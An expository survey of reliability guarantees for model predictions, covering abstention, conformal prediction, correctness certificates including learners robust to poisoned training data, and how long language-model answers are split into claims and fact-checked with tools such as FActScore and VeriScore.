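# Reliability guarantees for text written by large language models: certificates, abstention and checkable explanations

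## What do guarantees and abstention mean for a single prediction?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that produces text piece by piece. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. The text is fluent whether or not it is true, so a false sentence usually looks just like a true one. Research on reliability guarantees tries to show, under stated assumptions, that an answer is correct or that errors stay below a chosen rate. Most of the ideas come from classification, an older and simpler problem in which a program gives each input one label from a fixed list.

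*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a medical classifier that predicts from a scan of a patient's eye whether the retina is diseased. Suppose a version of it sorts scans into five grades, from healthy to very severe disease, and gets 95% of them right. About 50 of every 1,000 patients would then receive a wrong grade. The 95% figure is useful to the hospital that buys the software, but much less useful to a doctor assessing a single scan. It does not identify which patients received a wrong grade, and it is the same for a blurred image as for a clear image of a typical case.

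A per-prediction guarantee is an assurance that one particular output, such as the grade for an eye scan, is correct under certain assumptions. No system can offer this for every scan, since some images are poor and some eyes fall between two grades. So guarantees tend to come with abstention, which means the classifier can decline to answer and pass the scan to a specialist. The most demanding arrangement adds a certificate, which comes with the prediction and lets someone else check why it must be right, given the assumptions. For the eye scan, the certificate might be a short list of already graded scans that leaves only one possible grade, under a particular assumption about how images relate to grades. The doctor could check the list without trusting the classifier.

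### Selective prediction

To abstain, a system needs only a threshold and a score that tends to be higher when the prediction is right. Most classifiers already produce a candidate score, because their last step assigns every label a positive number, with the numbers summing to one, and the largest can serve as the score. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe its performance: the answer rate, which is the share of inputs it answers, and the error among the answers, which is the share of those answers that are wrong.

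Suppose some threshold lets the system answer 800 of the 1,000 scans, and 8 of the 50 mistakes are among those answers. The answer rate is 80%, and the error rate among the answers has fallen from 5% to 1%. A specialist now has to look at the other 200 scans, of which the classifier had 42 wrong and 158 right. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate further and sends more scans to the specialist. How far the error rate falls at a given answer rate depends on how well the score orders the scans. The system could answer 950 scans with no errors if all 50 mistakes had the lowest scores. If the scores were unrelated to whether the answers were right, abstaining would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the error rate among the remaining answers would stay at 5%.

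The "reject option" is usually credited to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the optimal rule to a paper Chow published in 1957. The rule assigns a loss to abstaining and compares it with the expected loss from answering. If a wrong grade has a loss of ten and using a specialist's time has a loss of one, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error on that scan exceeds one in ten. El-Yaniv and Wiener later introduced the name "selective classification" in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Papers in this tradition often call the answer rate "coverage", a word that means something else in conformal prediction.

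Minimising expected loss requires a common scale for errors and abstentions, which is often hard to set for, say, a missed disease and an hour of a specialist's time. One can instead fix the highest acceptable error and answer as often as possible, or fix the answer rate and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three aims lead to the same kind of strategy: rank inputs by their expected error, answer below a cut-off, abstain above it, and if necessary choose at random, with a set probability, for inputs exactly at the cut-off. Only the position of the cut-off depends on the aim. Nobody knows the expected error of each input, but the proof also shows that a score only needs to put the inputs in the right order, so its values need not be true probabilities.

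A classifier's scores may not even rank its predictions correctly by how likely they are to be right. Rudner and Toner point out that training rewards a classifier for accurate outputs, so there is no particular reason to think that a prediction scored at 99.9% is more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. The scores must also sum to one over the available labels, which leaves no room for "none of the above". In their example, a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes is shown a squashed bug and must still divide its scores among the digits. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An eye on the border between two grades is ambiguous, and two middling scores will often reveal it. A scan from a type of camera that was absent from the training data is novel, like the bug, and the classifier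 may well give a wrong label a high score.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to turn a score into a guarantee about the answered cases. Their procedure tries thresholds on labelled examples and computes, for each one, an upper limit on the true error, which is the rate at which so few observed mistakes would be very unlikely. It relies on this limit rather than the observed error because a threshold can meet the target on those examples by luck. Even 500 answers without a mistake justify a limit of only about 1.4%, if one accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the limit is wrong. A binary search keeps the number of thresholds small (about 13 for 5,000 examples), and the procedure splits the permitted chance of failure among them.

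One test of the system used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. With a target of 1% error and a 0.1% chance of missing that target, the system answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. If its score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 94% of images at the 1% target, around fifteen percentage points more than it did. The network is old, but this kind of guarantee is still typical. It covers the error rate over all answered images, so a user looking at one answered image learns only that it belongs to a group with few mistakes.

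### Split conformal prediction

A system that abstains gives the doctor nothing on the hard scans, even when it could have ruled out three grades of the five. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed it in the late 1990s. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues. The recipe, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, is short enough to give in full for the eye scans:

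1. Choose a score for any pairing of a scan with a grade, larger when the two fit badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that grade.
2. Take n scans that played no part in training and that a specialist has graded. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of each scan paired with its correct grade.
3. Choose an error level α, such as 0.1. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
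4. For a new scan, return every grade whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every grade to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.28. A clear scan, with 0.94 on "healthy", yields the single grade "healthy". A harder one, with 0.48 on "mild" and 0.41 on "moderate", yields both. The probability that the set contains the correct grade, called the coverage, is guaranteed to be at least 90%.

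This follows from an argument about ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new scan from the 99 calibration scans, its score, computed with its correct grade, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (ignoring ties). The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90 in 100. In that case it falls at or below the 90th calibration score, and step 4 puts the correct grade in the set. For general n, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ divided by n+1, which is at least 1−α and, without ties, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) starts from the same two bounds in its work on language models.

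The recipe uses n+1 because the new scan counts as one of the group. This also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight scans and α = 0.1, the recipe requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the only safe output is the full list of grades. The calibration set needs at least nine scans at this error level and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier gives the correct grades bad scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would contain random labels, but enough of them to include the right one as often as promised. Such sets would be useless, so a reported coverage of 90% means little without the size of the sets.

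The argument does need exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one source satisfy it, but independence is not required. Scans drawn at random without replacement from a hospital archive are also exchangeable, although each draw slightly changes what remains. The assumption fails when the new cases come from a different source. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method calibrated on medical scans from equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where only 5% of patients are infants. If the relation between scan and diagnosis is unchanged and one knows how the mix of patients has changed, reweighting the calibration scores can repair the guarantee. Rudner and Toner argue that the assumption often fails in deployment, that users often cannot detect the failure, and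 that the situations in which people most want a warning are the ones that break it. That seems right for novel inputs, so the camera problem remains.

The two methods can be combined by answering only when the conformal set contains a single grade, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sets miss the correct grade, and that 500 sets contain one grade each. If all the misses fall among those 500, a fifth of the answers are wrong, even though overall coverage is still 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the basic recipe cannot control this kind of error because a stricter threshold does not always make the remaining answers more accurate. Controlling accuracy among the answers requires a separate procedure, of the kind Geifman and El-Yaniv used.

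### How much does a guarantee promise?

The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method whose sets always contain the right label for group A and never for group B has 90% coverage overall but is useless for a patient in group B. Coverage also varies with the calibration set. Once a hospital has collected its 99 scans, its long-run coverage is fixed, but it may be above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points across possible sets of scans. With 1,000 scans, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

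A conditional guarantee is stronger because it holds within each group. A hospital can get one by running the recipe separately for A and B, with a threshold for each, if it can tell which group a new patient belongs to. Data can be scarce, though, because a calibration set of 99 contains about ten patients from group B, barely more than the nine the recipe needs at α = 0.1. Finer groups require even more graded scans, and a 90% guarantee within a group is still an average over the people in it. Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for every individual input, but Angelopoulos and Bates report that this is impossible to achieve in the most general case.

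A certificate applies to a single output. If it passes the check and the assumptions hold, that patient's grade is right, no matter how often the classifier errs on other patients. The grade can still be wrong if the assumptions are false, and they may be strong and hard to test. A system that answers only with a valid certificate may also have to abstain on most inputs.

All of this is harder for text because the conformal method scores every possible label, and nobody can list every possible answer in words. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adds that the resulting sets would be too large to use. Many answers can also be acceptable at once, as Rudner and Toner show with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so a calibration example has no single correct label.

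## When can a classifier prove that one prediction is right?

The certificate in the eye example was a short list of graded scans that left only one possible grade for the new scan. Such a list can exist only if something restricts how grades depend on images, since otherwise the new scan could have any grade. In learning theory, this restriction is a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules that each give every input a label. Realizability is the assumption that one rule in the class labels every input correctly.

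Suppose there are two labels, "healthy" and "diseased", and one measurement, the thickness of the retina in micrometres. The hypothesis class contains every rule of the form "diseased if thicker than some cut-off". The thickest healthy retina in the training data measures 280 and the thinnest diseased one 310, so the true cut-off lies between them. A new patient at 330 is above every cut-off that fits the data, so they must be diseased. A patient at 295 is above some of these cut-offs and below others, so the classifier abstains. The certificate for the patient at 330 is a single training example, the diseased retina at 310, because it rules out every cut-off above 310.

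The agreement region is the set of inputs to which all the rules that fit the data give the same label. A learner that answers inside this region and abstains outside it never makes a mistake, as long as realizability holds and the training labels are right. Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988) contains an early version of the idea, and El-Yaniv and Wiener later characterised the best such learner for data without errors. The proof does not need exchangeability, so a scan from an unfamiliar camera that falls in the region also gets the right label, provided the same true rule applies to it. Random sampling matters only for predicting how many inputs will fall in the region.

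### Training data with errors

One wrong label can invalidate the argument. If someone mislabelled the retina at 310, the true cut-off might be 340. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, considered a harder case, in which an adversary knows the new patient in advance and alters training examples to cause an error on that patient. Their robustly-reliable learner returns a label and a corruption budget b. The label is right if the true rule belongs to the class and the adversary altered at most b examples.

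To find b, the learner finds, for each label, the rule that gives the new scan that label with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the best rule for "diseased" makes 2 mistakes and the best rule for "healthy" makes 9. If the adversary altered at most 8 examples, the true rule makes at most 8 mistakes on the altered data, so it cannot label this scan "healthy". The learner returns "diseased" with b = 8. If the two counts are equal, it abstains.

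No learner can certify more than this. If a rival rule disagrees with the true one on the new scan and on 2b of the training examples, an adversary can relabel b of those examples to match the rival. The resulting data are b label changes away from each rule, so no learner can tell which one is true.

For linear rules with d measurements, and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the learner can certify at least 1 − π√d(2η + ε) of all inputs, where η is the share of altered training data and ε is a small allowance for sampling error. With η at 1%, ε at 0.1% and nine measurements, the guaranteed share is just over 80%. It falls to about 34% at 100 measurements and to zero from 230 upwards, although the share the learner can actually certify may be higher. Balcan and colleagues also extended the method to problems where no rule in the class is perfect. There, the adversary can force a mistake only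 on an input that every low-error rule in the class also gets wrong.

Most earlier theoretical defences certified only that a prediction is stable, meaning that a limited change to the training data would not have changed it. Levine and Feizi's method splits the data into portions, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote "diseased", an adversary has to flip 20 votes to force a tie, and each altered example affects only one portion. The prediction is therefore stable against 19 altered examples, but it may still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels everything negative is perfectly stable. Such a classifier would miss every diseased patient. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about small changes to the input, and describes a learner that returns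 a distance within which its prediction stays correct even if an adversary has moved the input.

Stability certificates have the practical advantage of being available for large neural networks, because they depend only on how the classifier works. A certificate of correctness also needs realizability, an assumption about the world that inspecting the classifier cannot confirm.

### Short certificates

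A doctor cannot check an argument that relies on 100,000 scans, so Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) asked in *Proofs as Explanations* how few training examples are enough to prove a prediction right. Their certificate for a label is a subset of the training data such that every rule in the class with at most b mistakes on the subset gives the new input that label. The subset explains the prediction, and also proves it right if the correct rule is in the class and makes at most b mistakes on the subset.

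Their main example uses halfspaces, which are rules with a flat boundary. In the simplest version, the rule multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and labels the patient "diseased" if the total is zero or more. Suppose two diseased patients in the training data have the measurements (2, 1) and (1, 3), and a new patient has (3, 4). Anyone can check by addition that the new measurements are the sum of the other two. For any weights, the new patient's total is therefore the sum of the two earlier totals. Every rule that fits the data makes both of those totals zero or more, so it also labels the new patient "diseased".

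The argument also works if we first multiply each training patient's measurements by any positive number, and it can include healthy patients if we reverse the signs of their measurements. If no combination of training patients produces the new patient, some rule that fits all the data gives the opposite label, and the classifier has to abstain. Carathéodory's theorem limits the length of the proof. If a point in d dimensions is a combination of this kind of many points, it is also a combination of at most d of them. With ten measurements, ten training patients are therefore always enough, however many the hospital has on file. If the rules' cut-off can differ from zero, the proof needs at most eleven.

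Singletons are simpler rules but have far longer certificates. Each rule in the class labels exactly one of n items positive. If the training data show that items 1 to n−1 are all negative, item n must be positive. Proving this requires all n−1 examples, because if one were missing, that item could be the positive one instead.

Certificate size therefore does not always match the VC dimension, learning theorists' usual measure of a class's complexity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is d for the simplest kind of halfspace, the same as the length of its certificates, but only 1 for singletons, whose certificates can be longer.

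The hollow star number, s, determines the worst-case size of a certificate. A hollow star is a list of labelled examples that no rule in the class fits, although some rule fits the list if any single example is removed. The number s is the length of the longest such list. Blum and colleagues proved that, with clean training data, every input in the agreement region has a certificate of at most s−1 examples, and that in the worst case that many are needed. The proof of the upper limit adds the input, with the wrong label, to its smallest certificate. No rule fits this longer list, because the certificate excludes that label. If any example is removed, some rule fits the rest, since otherwise there would be a smaller certificate. The longer list is therefore a hollow star with at most s examples, so the certificate has at most s−1. For halfspaces of the simplest kind, s is d+1, and for singletons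 it is n.

Corrupted data make certificates longer. If a large random training sample can certify the input at all, (b+1)(s−1) of its examples are enough. The proof combines b+1 non-overlapping certificates, so a rule that makes at most b mistakes must fit at least one of them perfectly. With ten measurements and b = 2, the doctor would have thirty patients to check. For training sets that are not random samples, the best known limit on certificate length for halfspaces grows much faster with b, and nobody knows whether this faster growth is necessary.

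Finding a short certificate can also require a very large training set, because some rules are wrong about the new input and right almost everywhere else. If such a rule differs from the truth on one input in 10,000, the learner needs at least thousands of examples to exclude it. Blum and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed, and these match up to a constant factor. In one case they study, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball, all of them are positive, and the new input lies halfway between the centre and the edge. The number of training examples needed to certify it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

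### Streams with inputs from an adversary

Later work has studied abstention on a stream of T inputs, some drawn from a fixed distribution and the rest chosen by an adversary. The adversary can choose as many as it likes, and the learner is not told which inputs are which. For each input, the learner predicts or abstains and then sees the correct label, which always follows one rule in the class. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but abstaining counts only if the input was drawn from the distribution. If the learner could not abstain, an adversary could keep forcing mistakes even for a class as simple as cut-offs on a line.

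How few errors a learner can guarantee depends on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner with this knowledge can keep its mistakes to the order of d log T, where d is the VC dimension, and abstain on at most two ordinary inputs in expectation. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that without it, errors must grow at least as fast as √T for some classes of VC dimension 1. The adversary in the proof divides the stream into about √T blocks, only one of which is ordinary, and the learner cannot tell which. Each abstention then has about a 1 in √T chance of counting as an error, and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong.

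Edelman and Goel's learner uses "robust witnesses", small sets of past examples that certify the label of another example and still certify it after the adversary adds more examples. For halfspaces in the plane, its errors grow roughly as T^(2/3). Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, reached roughly T^(3/4) for every class of finite VC dimension. For an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) in November 2026 and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, for a million inputs and a small d, this means about 1,000 errors instead of the roughly 32,000 given by T^(3/4). Against an adversary that reacts to the learner, similar results exist only for classes with extra structure, such as linear rules.

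These learners can handle any number of strange inputs, which conformal prediction cannot. But they make mistakes, and a user knows only that the total number of mistakes is limited, not whether a particular prediction is right. They also need someone to supply the right label, after every input in most versions and after every prediction in the versions that need the fewest labels.

### Assumptions that fail for text

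Certificates of correctness depend on three conditions: the true rule belongs to a known class, each input has one right label, and the training set is small enough to reason over. None of these conditions holds for long answers from a language model.

Nobody can specify a class of rules that is certain to contain the right way of answering questions and is also narrow enough to determine the answer. A very flexible class might contain it, but Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that a robustly-reliable learner must abstain whenever two rules in the class fit all the data and disagree about the new input. A flexible class nearly always contains two such rules. They propose measuring each rule's complexity and making the guarantee depend on the true rule being simple. Suppose the examples on a line change once, from positive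 to negative, and the new input lies among the positives. Any rule that fits the data and labels the new input negative must change label at least three times, so "positive" is right if the true rule changes fewer than three times. This works when it is reasonable to assume that the true rule is simple, but it is hard to think of a measure by which the true date of a battle is simpler than a false one.

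The proofs also work by excluding every label except one. If several wordings or answers are acceptable, two rules can disagree about a question and both be right, so disagreement is no longer a reason to abstain. Applying the proofs to text therefore requires first defining what makes a text correct.

Large training sets are a problem even for ordinary classifiers. For each new input, the general method of Balcan and colleagues trains the classifier once for every possible label. Blum and Saless call this generally impractical, though they found much faster methods for some simple classes of classifiers. For a language model, the general method would mean a new training run for every candidate answer. The training text also contains an unknown number of false statements, and certificates get longer as b rises.

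The singletons example suggests a further difficulty, though only by analogy, since a library is not a list of labelled examples. Suppose someone asks on which day of the year an obscure painter was born. Exactly one of the 366 possible answers is true, as in the singletons class with n = 366. Without a record of the birthday itself, a proof has to exclude the other 365 days one by one, and text about other painters' birthdays excludes none of them. A fact that follows from a few others is more like the halfspace example, where a few training patients are enough to prove the prediction. For an isolated fact, the only short certificate is a record of the fact itself. In the theory, b+1 correctly labelled copies of an input are enough to certify it when at most b examples are corrupt. The nearest equivalent in a library is several records of the birthday, but records all copied from the same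 mistaken register would give the same wrong date.

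## What would it mean for a long answer to be correct?

Before anyone can promise that a long answer is correct with 90% probability, they have to choose a test that every answer either passes or fails. The guarantees for classifiers used a test of this kind, such as whether the grade was right. Text needs one too, because the conformal method computes its threshold from calibration examples that somebody has labelled right or wrong, and a label like "mostly good" wouldn't work.

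The simplest test compares the answer with a reference answer written in advance. It rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and often true answers that are less specific than the reference. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme give the example of a model that is unsure which US city is the largest and replies "a coastal city". This is true of New York, but a test that looks for the name "New York" would mark it wrong.

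Mohri and Hashimoto define a correct answer as one that a reference text entails, meaning that the answer must be true if the reference is. The answer's wording and level of detail don't matter. The reference can be one sentence, the Wikipedia pages on a topic, or everything a Google search can reach. Their method for trimming answers, described later, relies on this definition.

Researchers usually split a long answer into claims, each of which a person can judge true or false on its own. A test can then require every claim to be true, or only a set fraction of them. An answer can meet either standard and still say too little, so a test can also require enough correct content to answer the question.

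These tests give different results even for a very short text. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a little-known software researcher, asked 29 language models for his biography and checked the results from his own knowledge. Suppose a model wrote: "Martin Monperrus took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 2007. Jean-Marc Jézéquel supervised his thesis on model-driven software engineering. He then did postdoctoral research at TU Darmstadt." The correct year is 2008, and three of the 29 models did make this mistake. The text contains five claims (university, year, supervisor, subject and postdoctoral post), and four are true.

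| Test | Verdict | Verdict with the year corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording as a reference biography | Fails | Fails, unless the wording happens to match |
| Entailed by a reference with all these facts | Fails | Passes |
| Entailed by a reference that omits the postdoctoral post | Fails | Fails |
| Every claim true | Fails | Passes |
| At least 75% of claims true, with five claims | Passes (80%) | Passes |
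| At least 75% of claims true, with each sentence as one claim | Fails (67%) | Passes |
| Answers "Where did he take his doctorate?" | Passes | Passes |
| Answers "Where does he work now?" | Fails | Fails |

### FActScore and its successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made claim-level checking standard with *FActScore*. They had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked these against English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its biographies, excluding cases where it declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

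The definition assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic check that estimated a system's average score with an error below 2%.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims it considers irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google searches. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both SAFE and FActScore treat every statement as checkable, including "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that a reader could verify, using the neighbouring sentences as context.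 Three raters who compared the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements.

VeriScore is still in use, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as its main measure, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested a newer method against VeriScore on 157 biographies with human labels. Its scores correlated closely with the human ones, but for a single biography they were off by about eight percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular text deserves a certificate.

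### Splitting text into claims

Nobody has a rule for where to stop splitting an answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim for each state, then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". When Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same collection of chatbot answers, the number of claims ranged from about 7,400 to 27,700. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found that the FActScore of identical biographies changed with the splitting method. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), human annotators of German administrative documents still disagreed about how finely to split the text after several rounds of guidelines.

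If the claims together have exactly the same meaning as the text, splitting them more finely doesn't affect whether they are all true, but it does change the fraction that are true, as it did for the biography. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one phrase about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims like this raise the fraction without making the text more accurate. Coarse claims can make the score too low. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". If only the year is wrong, a method that treats the sentence as one claim scores it zero. TriQua scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, and gives the sentence two out of three.

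Extraction can also add or lose content. Between 89% and 99% of the claims that Metropolitansky and Larson extracted followed from the source text, depending on the method. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that only one of 410 manually checked claims misstated the original answer. Lost content seems the bigger problem. VeriScore's claims captured 56% of the verifiable information in the sentences Metropolitansky and Larson tested, against 88% for their own method, Claimify. With VeriScore, a guarantee that every extracted claim is true would leave the other 44% unchecked.

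Taking a claim out of its paragraph can also change its meaning. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The bare claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" can pass a fact check because it matches a page about someone else with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to verify, because a page could confirm or refute the medal without mentioning either. In a test with artificial evidence, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that extra detail of this kind could cause problems for about 6% of claims.

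Metropolitansky and Larson measured the effect of missing context by checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The two verdicts conflicted for 11% to 14% of claims, whichever extraction method and search engine they used.

### Claims that nobody can settle

Many claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from vetted sources. The evidence supported 49% of the claims and refuted 13%. It neither supported nor refuted another 29%, although the annotators had about nine pages to consult for each claim. The remaining 9% were opinions or similar statements with no truth value.

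The share of true claims depends on how one counts undecided claims and opinions. It is 79% if one counts only the supported and refuted claims, 53% if undecided claims count as errors, and 49% if opinions do too. A guarantee that ignores undecided claims covers less of the text than a reader may assume, but many good answers will fail to meet one that treats them as errors.

Song and colleagues' annotators had the same difficulty with 320 claims from a wide range of topics. Google results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. Often the results confirmed each part of a claim but not the connection between them. One of their examples is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A search can confirm that the impeachment happened, but whether it set that precedent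 is a matter of historical interpretation.

The reference can have gaps and mistakes. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven conflicted with a whole Wikipedia page rather than with any one sentence, often because the page left out something it should have included if it were true. Five were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself. Gaps make the entailment test too strict, so some true answers fail, but the answers that pass are still true. Mistakes are more dangerous because they can let false answers pass.

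The right answer to a question can also change over time. This is true of 46% of the questions in Niwa and colleagues' collection, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, so they date every label. Without dates, a calibration set labelled in January can't support a definite claim about an answer given in June.

### When true claims are not enough

A text can mislead even if each of its claims is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) builds a test from this idea. In one of its examples, a man is violent towards his partner, who leaves him and later goes out with someone else. If the retelling puts the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or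 not its statements are literally true.

In one study, researchers rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes to make them misleading, then measured how often each checking method scored the faithful version higher. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best method, in which GPT-4o mini compared the whole summary with its source, reached 64%. Newer models may do better when they read the whole text, but a method that checks each claim separately cannot detect a change in the order of events, however good the model.

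A measure that checks only the claims in a text also misses omissions, as Wanner and colleagues acknowledge. A one-line biography with one true claim gets a perfect FActScore. SAFE and VeriScore therefore give credit for more supported claims, up to a target of K. If K is 20 and an answer has nine supported claims out of ten, its precision is 90% but its recall is 9/20, or 45%. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, here 60%. The choice of K can change the score considerably. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95% on SAFE's question set with K at 64 and 66% with K at 178. VeriScore sets K at the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so the standard for completeness depends on which models are tested.

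Counting claims also ignores their importance. One answer that Niwa and colleagues collected gives the correct number for calling an ambulance in Japan but wrongly states that calling one normally costs money. The user had asked about the fee, but a plain count gives both claims equal weight. Only 25% of all the claims answered the question directly. An answer can therefore get the user's question wrong even if 90% of its claims are correct.

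Some requests have no correct answer in this sense. Song and colleagues found about 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, and only 0.03 when it wrote stories. A story with no claims trivially satisfies "every claim is true" but gets a VeriScore of zero, and neither result measures the story's quality. Medical advice may contain checkable statements about a drug, but "you should rest for a week" is wise or unwise rather than true or false. A plan can at least be tested against stated conditions, such as a budget and a deadline.

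### The arithmetic of length

Requiring every claim to be true is the strictest of the claim-based tests, and it gets harder to meet as answers get longer. If an answer has thirty claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are true is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. To reach 90% for the whole answer, each claim would need a 99.65% chance of being true. Thirty is a realistic number, since the biographies in the FActScore study averaged between 26 and 41 facts.

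Errors in real text are not independent. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of a biography, and suggest that earlier mistakes may lead to later ones. If errors cluster, more answers contain none, so the 40% estimate may be too low. Without assuming anything about how errors are related, the probability that all thirty claims are true could be anywhere from 10%, if no answer contains more than one error, to 97%, if all the errors fall in the same 3% of answers.

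A system may get 97% of its individual claims right but produce fully correct answers only 40% of the time. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, treat claims and whole answers as separate problems. The first is to give each claim a reliable probability of being true, and the second is to choose a set of claims that are all true with high probability.

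### Who decides what is correct?

A person or program has to label the calibration data, and the guarantee covers only that judge's standard of correctness. Mohri and Hashimoto state this explicitly. Their theorem holds whether the judge is a domain expert, a crowd worker or a program, as long as each verdict is yes or no.

Human judges agree well when they have little to interpret. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified reference answers. Their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) asked five people to judge 30 responses for historical revisionism, and their agreement was only 0.56 on a similar scale. Agreement was 0.73 when annotators checked Song and colleagues' claims against search results.

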